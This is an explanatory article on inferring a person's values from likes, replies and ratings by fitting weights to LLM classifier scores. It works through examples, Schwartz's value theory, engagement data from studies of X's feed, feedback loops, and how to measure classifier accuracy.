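# Inferring a person's values from their ratings through automated classifiers

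## From likes and dislikes to a value profile: the steps and the terms

A value profile describes what matters to a person, such as whether caring for others comes before or after tradition, security or success. Psychologists usually build one from a questionnaire. Some computer systems are designed to infer one from behaviour instead. They collect a person's reactions to posts, films or chatbot answers, use an automated classifier to score each item for the qualities it expresses, and find the weights on those scores that best explain the reactions. Their designers can then interpret the weights as the person's values.

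Consider an imagined user, Ana, who has rated four posts on a scale from −3 (strong dislike) to +3 (strong like).

| Post | Caring score | Tradition score | Ana's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a family after a house fire | 6 | 0 | +3 |
| A town keeps up its centuries-old procession | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| A grandmother cooks an old family recipe for a sick friend | 4 | 4 | +1 |
| A review of a phone's battery life | 0 | 0 | 0 |

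A language model produces the two columns of scores. It is given each post along with definitions of caring and tradition, and it scores the post from 0 to 6 on each value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of this kind for posts on X, formerly Twitter. A 6 means the post strongly expresses the value, and a 0 means the post either has nothing to do with the value or contradicts it.

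The next step, called the fit, is to search for two weights, one per quality, that turn the scores into Ana's ratings. Weights of 0.5 for caring and −0.25 for tradition reproduce her ratings exactly. For the grandmother's recipe, 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 1, the rating Ana gave. Anyone who reads these weights as values would conclude that Ana values caring and has little regard for tradition.

A ranking algorithm can then apply the weights to posts Ana has never seen. A post with a caring score of 3 and a tradition score of 0 gets 1.5, and a post with 2 for caring and 6 for tradition gets −0.5, so the first ranks higher in her feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues rank feeds by the same kind of weighted sum, with a weight between −1 and 1 on each of 19 values. A chatbot designer can also use such weights to steer what the chatbot writes for Ana.

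In symbols, x is the list of an item's true qualities, x̂ ("x-hat") the list of the classifier's scores for them, y the rating and w the list of the person's weights. With K dimensions, meaning K qualities on which the classifier scores items, the model is

y ≈ w·x + noise, where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K.

The noise covers everything else that affected the rating, such as Ana's mood or a slip of the thumb. Nobody observes x directly, so the fit uses x̂ and produces an estimate of the weights, ŵ, which may be some distance from w. The weighted sum also assumes that each dimension contributes independently of the others. If Ana liked old customs only when somebody was being kind, no pair of weights could express that. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and keep the linear form as a starting point that people can interpret.

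### Ratings, preferences and values

A rating is any recorded reaction to an item, such as a like, a dislike, an upvote, a reply, a score, or a choice between two items. A preference is a person's ranking of particular options. *Preferences* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ana prefers this post to that one", which exists in the mind and is separate from the act of choosing. A value is broader than a preference. It is a goal that a person treats as a guide across situations. This definition follows *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012), which adds that such goals vary in importance from person to person. Getting from ratings to values takes three inferences.

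One step infers a preference from a rating. Ana's −1 for the procession counts as evidence that she would rather see something else, but she may have been annoyed with whoever posted it. Replies are even harder to interpret because people also reply to what makes them angry, a confusion that Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes in X's feed. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) borrows the name "inversion problem" for the general difficulty of inferring a state of mind from behaviour, which requires separating what the person wanted from habit, impulse, constraint and context. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed removing the gap between behaviour and preference by defining preferences in terms of choice. Most economists did not follow him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

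Another inference is from the score, x̂, to the quality, x. The score is a proxy for how strongly the post expresses caring, and the difference between the two is measurement error. This definition assumes that the post contains a true amount of caring, which is not always clear. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post reading "Not all disabilities are visible!" Annotators agreed that it expresses concern for equality and does not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble in judging others, and some saw much less humility in it. If Ana is in the first group, the x that influenced her rating is her own reading of the post, and even a score that accurately measured the average reader's impression would not capture it.

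The last inference, from the weight to the value, goes furthest beyond the data. Ana's weight of 0.5 on caring means that one more point of caring in a post goes with half a point more in her rating, which describes only how she rates posts. Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from attitudes and norms because values apply beyond specific actions, objects and situations. A weight fitted to one feed comes from a single kind of situation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe an imaginary user, Jeanne, who wants a feed full of selflessness but raises the weight on achievement because she likes to hear how her colleagues are getting on. Her weight reflects something she wants to see, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that she is ambitious.

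Much of the research on aligning AI systems with human values skips this step. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and report that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that preferences leave out the "thick" content of values. In Ana's case, two people could rank the same four posts identically and get the same weights, even if one did so out of religious duty and the other because her own family's house had once burned down.

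From here on, a value profile is the set of a person's weights on value dimensions, read as a description of what she values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use the term slightly differently in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, and the difference matters for any comparison. They take 19 priorities from the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), the standard survey of such values, and express each relative to the person's own average. A negative number in their profiles means that a value matters less to the person than her other values do, whereas a negative weight means that she marks posts down for expressing it. Ana's two weights, for example, are 0.5 and −0.25, and subtracting their average, 0.125, gives 0.375 and −0.375. A second user with weights of 0.75 and 0 ends up with the same two numbers, though she doesn't mark posts down for expressing tradition.

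### The Schwartz values

Most researchers who build value profiles take their dimensions from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 1992 he set out ten values and argued that people recognise them in every society, because every society has to meet people's physical needs, coordinate social life, and provide for the survival and welfare of groups. Schwartz and colleagues later divided the ten into 19 narrower values, which fall into four groups.

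| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought; self-direction in action; stimulation (excitement and novelty); hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by social standards); dominance (control over people); resources (control through wealth); face (public image) |
| Conservation | personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others); humility |
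| Self-transcendence | caring (for people close to one); dependability; universal concern (equality and justice for all); preservation of nature; tolerance |

The values form a circle. The table lists them in order around it, so tolerance, the last entry, sits next to self-direction in thought, the first. Values are close together if a person can pursue both in a single act, and far apart if not. Defying an authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but violates conformity. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz notes that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Trade-offs among the values at stake guide action, so a person's order of priorities is more informative than the importance of any one value alone.

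Schwartz and colleagues describe the circle of values as a continuum of motives, like a colour wheel, with borders drawn partly for convenience. A researcher can divide it into 19 values, ten values or four groups. Hedonism belongs partly to both openness and self-enhancement, face lies between power and security, and humility may come from concern for others or from compliance with their expectations. The distances round the circle are not necessarily equal, so two values that look exactly opposite may not be the pair most in conflict.

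w·x has none of this structure. Each weight can take any value regardless of the others, so a fit can give Ana large positive weights on both tradition and self-direction in thought without any sign that the theory predicts a conflict between them. Such a result might come from a flaw in the scores, or it might mean that Ana likes reading about things she would never combine in one act.

### Who builds value profiles

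Feed designers want an alternative to ranking by engagement, meaning predicted clicks, likes and shares. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think engagement ranking already favours some values, mainly short-term individual ones such as enjoyment and novelty, though nobody decided that it should. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reorders a user's X feed by any of 78 values. They drew on six earlier catalogues, some made for social media, and their list includes qualities such as humour that are not among Schwartz's 19 values.

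Values are useful for personalising language models because they carry over to new situations. People who ask a chatbot for advice nearly always bring a new situation, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that traces of past behaviour are too fragmentary and too tied to particular situations to help. Their system multiplies the priority a person gives each value by a score for that value's relevance to the question, then steers the answer toward the two values with the highest products. This is close to Schwartz's account, in which a value influences action when it is both relevant in the context and important to the person. In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) infer weights on attributes such as "emotional" and "concise" from a few dozen choices, because they hold that most people struggle to spell out complex preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues put the inferred weights into plain sentences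 so that the person can correct them.

Social researchers use profiles to study groups and arguments. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, gathered 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 users of the discussion site Reddit and counted how often each user touched on each of the ten original values. They assumed that people mention most what matters most to them. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) covers whole Reddit communities and separates how much a community talks about a value from whether the community supports or opposes it.

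These projects use different parts of the process that Ana's data went through. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention learning weights from past behaviour as one option, but in their own studies they take them from a questionnaire or from sliders that users set. Kim and colleagues learn weights from choices, but their attributes are mostly stylistic. Evidence that one part works therefore doesn't show that the whole process works.

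### Where distortion enters

A profile can be wrong even when it fits the ratings perfectly, as Ana's four ratings show. Suppose the classifier is biased and gives caring only half the correct score, so that the posts get 3, 0, 2 and 0. The weight on caring then has to double, to 1.0, to produce the same ratings. Ana now looks twice as responsive to caring as she is, and the error can't be detected from the fit.

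Even with flawless scores, the choice of dimensions can do as much damage. Suppose the posts about the fire and the grandmother were also the funny ones, with humour scores of 6 and 4 against 0 for the others. Weights of 0 on caring and 0.5 on humour would fit as well as the original pair, and so would any split of the 0.5 between the two. If the designer didn't score humour, the whole 0.5 would go to caring. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would guess that the student wanted small classes and the liberal arts, and would ignore that Brown comes first in the alphabet. A standard statistical model of choice has no built-in way to tell which differences are worth considering.

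With only four ratings, one mistake can change the profile substantially, even when it has just two dimensions. If Ana had accidentally rated the procession +1 instead of −1, the best-fitting weights (those with the smallest total squared error) would be about 0.41 for caring and 0.05 for tradition, and her dislike of tradition would no longer appear. With all 19 Schwartz values, four ratings cannot determine the weights even if Ana makes no mistakes, because infinitely many profiles can fit them equally well.

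## What a like, a reply or a comparison tells about a person

Ana rated the four posts on a scale from −3 to +3, so each number measured how much she liked a post. Most systems instead record behaviour, such as a tap on a heart, an angry reply or forty seconds spent on one post. A designer has to turn each of these into a number before the fit can begin.

How a designer counts replies can reverse the ranking of a person's inferred values. Suppose Ana likes a post that scores 6 for caring and 0 for tradition. She then replies to a post that scores 0 for caring and 4 for tradition, calling the custom it describes cruel. If the designer counts a like and a reply as +1 each, her weights are about 0.17 for caring and 0.25 for tradition, so she seems to value tradition more. If the designer counts this reply as −1, her weight for tradition is −0.25.

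### Reasons to react other than approval

A like usually signals approval, but Ana may like her cousin's holiday photos out of politeness, because the cousin would notice if she didn't. She may also like everything from a favourite account out of habit. A like under news of a death expresses sympathy. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes a participant who once liked a conspiracy post and then got many similar posts that they didn't want.

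A dislike shows that something put Ana off, but not what it was. If she taps "not interested" on a post condemning cruelty to a dog because the photograph upset her, the fit lowers her weight on caring, since the post strongly expresses that value, even though she was upset because she cares. X weights such signals heavily. It predicts how likely a user is to take each action on a post, multiplies each probability by a fixed number of points, and uses the total in ranking. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a digital agency's reading of the code that X released in August, lists −43.2 points for "not interested" and 0.5 for a like. Negative feedback also had a high weight in Twitter's 2023 formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*. The article welcomed this as a way for users to teach the algorithm what they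 don't want.

Dwell time, the time a person spends on a post, needn't involve a decision. Ana may linger because a post is long or confusing, because she is curious about a car crash, or because she has put her phone down to answer the door. The agency's list gives dwell time only 0.004 points. The points reflect how often people do something as well as how much X values it, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean X considers dwell time worthless.

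An upvote on a site like Reddit moves an item up the page for everyone, so Ana may upvote a dull notice about contaminated water because she thinks her neighbours should see it. That upvote reflects her values more than her taste. She may also upvote a comment because it already has a thousand votes, or because it supports her side in an argument.

A choice between two items, or pairwise choice, removes the effect of how generously a person rates in general, because somebody who likes nearly everything and somebody who likes almost nothing can make identical choices. But it gives only relative information. If Ana dislikes both items, her choice shows only which one she dislikes less, and if both score 4 for caring, it doesn't show how much weight she gives to caring. She may also pick the shorter of two chatbot answers because she is reading on a phone, or the first because she never finished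 the second.

### Stated values and engagement on X

The most direct evidence on how often these other motives matter comes from a study of X users. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants completed a survey of their values and installed a browser extension that collected their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, and their For You feed, which X's algorithm selects and ranks.

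A language model trained on human annotations scored the posts on the 19 Schwartz values. The researchers used regression to estimate whether expressing each value raised or lowered the chance that X would promote a followed account's post into For You. The scores overlapped so much that four combinations of them accounted for 90% of the variation across all 19 values, so the main regression used those four.

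X's algorithm favoured posts that expressed conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, and demoted those that expressed caring, dependability, universal concern and the preservation of nature. Epstein and colleagues compared this pattern with what people said they valued. They ranked the 19 values by their importance to each participant and again by how strongly the algorithm promoted them, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means that the orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. They made the same comparison for the posts that participants liked, reposted and replied to in the following 24 hours.

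| Compared with people's stated values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from accounts they follow | 0.302 | – | – |
| Values the algorithm promotes | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values the algorithm promotes (replication) | – | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values people think it promotes | – | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they like | – | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they repost | – | 0.408 | 0.284 |
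| Values in posts they reply to | – | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People choose to follow accounts that broadly share their values, and Democrats and Republicans do so to the same degree. The selection X's algorithm then makes from those accounts runs mildly against their values. The correlation is weak (−0.150), but its 95% confidence interval (−0.169 to −0.132) is well below zero. The result for Democrats held up in a preregistered replication, whose analysis the team fixed in advance. For Republicans the correlation changed sign, so the evidence that the algorithm works against their values is poor. Both groups believed that the feed matched their values better than it did.

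The paper's correlations show that likes and reposts match people's stated values in both parties. Stanford HAI's account of the study contradicts this, reporting that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. In their own article for Fast Company Middle East, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers more accurately write that people engage with plenty of posts that reflect their values but often reply to posts that clash with them. This is still too broad, because the average correlation for replies is negative only among Democrats.

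The evidence on replies is also thin. The engagement data are 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 replies if the percentage refers to those 961 events. With six or seven events per person, nobody could fit 19 separate weights for each participant, so the correlations must rest on patterns across many users. They suggest that likes and reposts are better evidence of values than replies, but they don't show that Ana's likes would reveal her own priorities. Any errors in the classifier's scores would also affect all of these figures.

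To explain the gap between the parties, Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats reply to posts they object to, X's algorithm treats the replies as interest and shows them more posts like those, and the new posts provoke more replies. The researchers call this a flywheel and say they have not tested it causally. The explanation depends on replies counting for far more than likes. Epstein and colleagues cite Twitter's 2023 code, which gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight even if they were only 6.8% of reactions and the rest were likes.

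X has since changed its formula. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the code published in August gives a reply about 5 points and a like 0.5. At that ratio, the replies' share in the same calculation would fall to about 42%. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in response to the study that the algorithm no longer favours replies as it once did. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) quotes a post in which Bier called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait and said that X knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". The month before, X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

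Bier published no data with that claim, and the change came almost two years after the researchers collected their feeds, so the claim doesn't contradict their results. If anything, it supports the mechanism they proposed. It also suggests a way to interpret replies, since a reply is more likely to be a quarrel, and less likely to be conversation, when it goes to a stranger rather than a friend. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported the change in July. The August code adds 15 points to a reply between two people who follow each other, which may be the boost Bier meant.

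Another complication is that some people write posts to provoke replies. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of X's code in early December 2026, Mick describes labels for posts that push people to reply, and a rule that gives such posts no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active. Mick also puts a like at 0.708 points, up from 0.5 in August, so the ratio of a reply's points to a like's may have changed again.

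### What people say they want to see

Researchers can also interpret a reaction by asking the person whether they want more of the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in a preregistered audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. A browser extension hid the tweets during collection. The users then viewed all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

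Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the answers vary). But they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's feed. Engagement is therefore some evidence of what people want, but on politics it can indicate the opposite.

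The audit also gives a reason to be careful with stated answers, because it suggests that a considered answer can express partisanship along with any broader value. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much as before towards the opposing side. The exercise drew on only about 20 tweets per user, half of them picked for engagement, so it can't show what people would choose from everything on the platform.

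Kim and colleagues compared the stated wishes of Americans aged 18 to 24 with their behaviour. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with those sources significantly more.

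In interviews, participants arranged up to 15 posts into a feed for an imaginary person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. But the sample was only 20 people, and the researchers had excluded four who showed no gap between coins and behaviour, so the study can illustrate the gap but can't show how common it is. The researchers used imaginary people so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good, but this means the feeds reveal what participants thought suitable for somebody else.

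Two participants in that study made choices that misrepresented their values, though neither acted out of impulse or anger. Both wanted to build an educational and trustworthy feed, but they knew too little about American politics and news outlets to tell which sources were reliable. They chose attention-grabbing posts instead, much as an engagement algorithm would. A model fitted to their choices would give little weight to accuracy, even though accuracy was one of their goals.

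Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than answers, because what people say may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear. The experiments in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* suggest that behaviour and answers capture different things. People were more likely to choose what they actually wanted than what they ideally wanted, and they enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A designer who wants to describe people's values would therefore have reason to use different data from one who wants to predict clicks.

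### Two selves and one record of behaviour

More behavioural data will not necessarily show whether a reaction expresses an impulse or a considered preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) demonstrates this with a model of a person with two selves. The impulsive self responds only to the current item, while the reflective self considers the whole session. The paper treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. It compares the problem to a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps, and the host can't tell whether the guest would like a refill or would rather have the bowl moved elsewhere.

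In the model, a person reads items one after another. While the reflective self is interested, it gains an average of v from each item, and it always gives up W, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self, with probability p, finds an item appealing enough to go straight on to the next, whatever the reflective self wants. If the person visits the platform at all,

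average number of items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The second term of each formula covers the items that the person reads after the reflective self wants to stop. These items make the session longer and the person worse off. If the average benefit would be negative, the reflective self avoids the platform altogether. Suppose v is 6 and W is 1 for both Ana and another user, Ben.

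| | q (interest lasts) | p (impulse continues) | Average items read | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 49 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 1 |

Ana reads because the content interests her. Ben gets almost nothing out of it and mostly reads because he can't stop. Sessions of any given length are exactly as common for Ben as for Ana, so a larger sample of session lengths would not help to tell them apart. A session's length is the sum of two independent waiting times, minus one. One wait depends on q and the other on p. Ben's values of q and p are Ana's swapped, which leaves the distribution of the sum unchanged.

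Session data alone can't distinguish Ana from Ben, but a few survey answers about how they felt after long sessions could. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that satisfaction eventually rises with session length when q is larger than p, and eventually falls when p is larger. With these numbers, a session of 20 items is worth an average of 92.5 to Ana and −6.5 to Ben. Behaviour outside the sessions can also help. If a platform makes its content steadily harder to put down, engagement rises until the user decides on reflection to stay away, and suddenly quits.

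Fitted weights have the same ambiguity. Suppose 60% of Ana's ratings come from her reflective self, with a weight of 0.5 on caring, and 40% from her impulsive self, with a weight of −0.25. If she is equally likely to rate any post impulsively, the fitted weight tends towards the average, 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2. Someone who always responds to caring with a weight of 0.2 would get the same fitted weight. To tell the two cases apart, the designer would need other information, such as how quickly Ana reacted or what she later said about the post.

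The model is deliberately simple and assumes that all items come from the same unchanging mix. Treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones is a judgement. The paper doesn't claim that everything with impulsive appeal is bad for people, since some content appeals to both selves. It also shows that engagement can mislead even without impulse. A long series of instructional videos holds people's attention for longer than one short video that answers their question, but may be worth less to them.

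### Missing ratings and the feedback loop

Even if Ana's ratings are sincere, she can only rate posts she sees, and a ranking algorithm decides which ones those are. She also doesn't react to most of the posts she sees. In data from Epstein and colleagues, there was roughly one like, repost or reply for every 33 posts viewed. If a designer treats every missing reaction as indifference, posts Ana never saw count the same as posts she scrolled past and posts she enjoyed without reacting.

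Selection of this kind can remove a value from a profile even if every rating and score is correct. Suppose Ana's rating of a post is 0.5 times its caring score, plus 2 if a friend wrote it, and the designer scores caring but ignores friendship.

| Post | Caring score | From a friend | Ana's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | 0 |
| B | 0 | yes | 2 |
| C | 2 | no | 1 |
| D | 2 | yes | 3 |

Across all four posts, Ana's average rating is 1 when the caring score is 0 and 2 when the score is 2. It rises by 0.5 for each point of caring, which is the correct weight. Suppose the algorithm predicts that Ana won't like post A and leaves it out. The only remaining post without caring comes from a friend, and Ana rates it 2. Her average for the two caring posts is also 2, so the estimated weight on caring is 0. The estimate is wrong because the algorithm selected posts based on friendship, which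 affects Ana's ratings but is missing from the fit. If the designer had scored friendship too, the three remaining posts would have been enough to recover both effects.

If the algorithm shows Ana no posts about tradition, her ratings contain no evidence of how much she values it. Many fitting methods keep weights small when evidence is lacking, so they would give tradition a weight of 0, as if she were indifferent to it.

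The problem can grow once a profile is used to choose what a person sees. Suppose an early mistake gives Ana a weight of −0.25 on tradition when the true figure is +0.25. A post scored 4 for tradition and 0 for caring gets a predicted rating of −1 and drops to the bottom of her feed. She would have rated it +1, but she never sees it, so she never gives the rating that could have corrected the profile. The flywheel that Epstein and colleagues propose would instead show her more of what the algorithm has misread, and the algorithm would treat each new angry reply as further confirmation.

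Using only posts from accounts that Ana follows would not remove the problem entirely. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so past rankings influence whom they follow. Ranking also changes what people write, because they learn which posts get attention. One remedy is to show Ana some posts at random, whatever her profile predicts, and ask her about them directly. Her answers would supply the missing ratings and let the designer find errors, though her feed would be a little worse whenever the profile was right.

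## How automated classifiers score content for values

The fit requires both Ana's ratings and a score for every post on every value. There are far too many posts for people to score by hand. Researchers used to count words from a list for each value, or train a program on thousands of labelled sentences. Many now write instructions for a general-purpose language model instead.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Their prompt starts with the names and short definitions of Schwartz's 19 values. Tradition, for example, is "maintaining and preserving cultural, family, or religious traditions". The prompt then instructs GPT-4o to rate the post from 0 to 6 on each value, and to count a value as reflected if the post supports it. Two example posts follow, with scores that the researchers assigned by hand. The new post comes last, along with its pictures, any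 post it quotes, and the titles and descriptions of its links. The researchers ask for all 19 scores at once because the values are related to one another.

One example announces a government initiative on women's health research. The researchers gave it 5 for dependability and universal concern, 4 for caring, 3 for tolerance and 0 for every other value. GPT-4o gave a post about winning promotion at Amazon 6 for achievement, 5 for self-direction in action, 3 for dominance and 0 for caring. In a set of 212,663 posts, most scored 0 on any given value, although 94.4% scored above 0 on at least one.

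Technical choices also affect the scores. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues score a reply by averaging the scores of all the posts in the conversation, so a cruel reply in a kind conversation can still score fairly high for caring. They ran GPT-4o with some randomness, so a second run could produce different scores. Other systems derive a score from how much a prompt changes the probability of a text, rather than asking for a rating.

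### Posts that attack a value

A post that attacks a value gets 0 for it, just like a post that ignores it, so a fit can miss strong evidence of what a person values. Suppose Ana values tolerance and gives −3 to a post that mocks a town for welcoming a mosque. The post's tolerance score is 0, and any weight multiplied by 0 is 0, so no weight on tolerance can explain her dislike. If the post also scores 4 for tradition, the fit can attribute her dislike to tradition instead, since a weight of −0.75 would reproduce her rating exactly.

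The same problem affects ranking. If Ana cares only about tolerance, the attack and the phone review get the same score. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues break ties by keeping X's original order, so the attack could appear first if X's algorithm had ranked it higher.

The problem is worse if a classifier counts opposition to a value as expression of it. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein and colleagues used a similar prompt to find posts for people to annotate, but told the model that a post reflects a value if it "either supports or opposes" it. That definition is sensible for finding relevant posts, but using the resulting scores to fit a person's values would reverse the conclusion about Ana.

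| How the scale treats opposition | Tolerance score of the attack | Tolerance weight that explains Ana's −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0 | 0 | none |
| Counts as expression | 6 | −0.5 |
| Counts as negative | −6 | +0.5 |

Only the last scale leads to the conclusion that Ana values tolerance.

*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* uses separate classifiers for relevance and stance. The first estimates the probability that a text is relevant to a value. If that probability is above 0.5, the second estimates the text's stance towards the value on a scale from −1 to 1. The annotator guidelines in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) count "I never went to church" as expressing tradition, even though it contradicts that value. The Reddit communities that express tradition most include r/religion, r/AskAPriest and r/atheism, so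 relevance alone would not distinguish r/atheism from the other two. Stance is hard to judge, though. Two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Another approach gives each value two scores. *Human Value Classification with pyvalues* (GESIS, 2026), a tutorial for social scientists, describes a classifier with one score for whether the text describes a situation that fulfils the value ("attained") and another for whether the situation works against it ("constrained"). For 19 values, this makes 38 scores. A fit could then give Ana separate weights for posts in which tolerance is attained and posts in which it is constrained. Many studies discard the distinction. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) merges the two labels, as does the official evaluation of the competition for which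 the classifier was built.

Even the pair of scores doesn't capture the attitude of a post's author. The second example in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' prompt is a post in which someone filming in a war zone reports that a child carrying a white flag has been killed. By GESIS's definition, the situation constrains caring. But the researchers gave the post 6 for caring, because its author is appalled. Ana might like that post and hate one that celebrated the same death, and a classifier would need to score the author's stance to distinguish the two posts.

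Language models don't always distinguish opposing a value from showing no evidence of it, even when the instructions require it. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use language models to score people's chat messages from 1 (acts against the value) to 5 (strongly demonstrates it), with a separate code for no evidence. In early tests, Google's Gemma 3 gave a 1 in 38% of the ratings where it reported any evidence, compared with 3.4% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2. In more than two-thirds of the cases where Gemma 3 gave a 1, GPT-5.2 found no evidence. Spelling out the distinction in the prompt reduced Gemma 3's share of 1s to 20%. Koo and colleagues found some of the remaining 1s defensible and concluded that the models have different standards of evidence. Putting off work, for instance, could be read as a slight rejection of conformity or as no evidence either way.

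### Two measures of accuracy

To test their classifier, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings of about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. They treated the average human rating as the consensus. GPT-4o's scores had a mean absolute error of 0.95, which means that they were 0.95 points from the consensus on average. An individual's ratings were 1.07 points from the average of the other raters. GPT-4o was therefore slightly closer to the consensus than a typical person was. The paper's table of results shows it doing worse than a person on three values: stimulation, achievement and personal security. (The paper's text lists hedonism instead of personal security, which doesn't match the table.)

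*Whose Values?* supplied the human ratings. Epstein and colleagues collected posts from the X feeds of 281 American users, removed those that were incomprehensible or unsuitable, and sampled the rest so that rarer values would be represented. They then recruited 1,079 Americans, who each passed a short test on the meaning of the values before rating 30 posts. This produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts.

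They instead measured agreement by calculating, for each post, the rank correlation between one person's ratings of the 19 values and another set of ratings.

| Compared with an individual's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 0.294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, calibrated to the individual | 0.334 |

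On this measure, unmodified GPT-4o's ratings match a person's less closely than another person's ratings do. After fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, they match more closely than another person's do. The researchers took 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each, kept the 600 on which raters agreed most, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce the average ratings. The fine-tuned model's ratings matched an individual's about as closely as the average of eight or more other people's ratings did.

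So GPT-4o without fine-tuning looks better than a person in one paper and worse in the other. The prompts differed, since Epstein and colleagues gave the unmodified model no examples, and so did the measures. The first measure compares a score with an average. Individuals' ratings contain quirks that an average smooths out, so any scorer with fewer quirks has an advantage. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this low variance as one reason language models can estimate a group's average opinion better than members of the group can. The second measure compares only the order of the scores with the order of one person's ratings.

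An invented post with five values shows how far apart the two measures can be.

| | Caring | Tolerance | Humility | Tradition | Face | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other raters | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Classifier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

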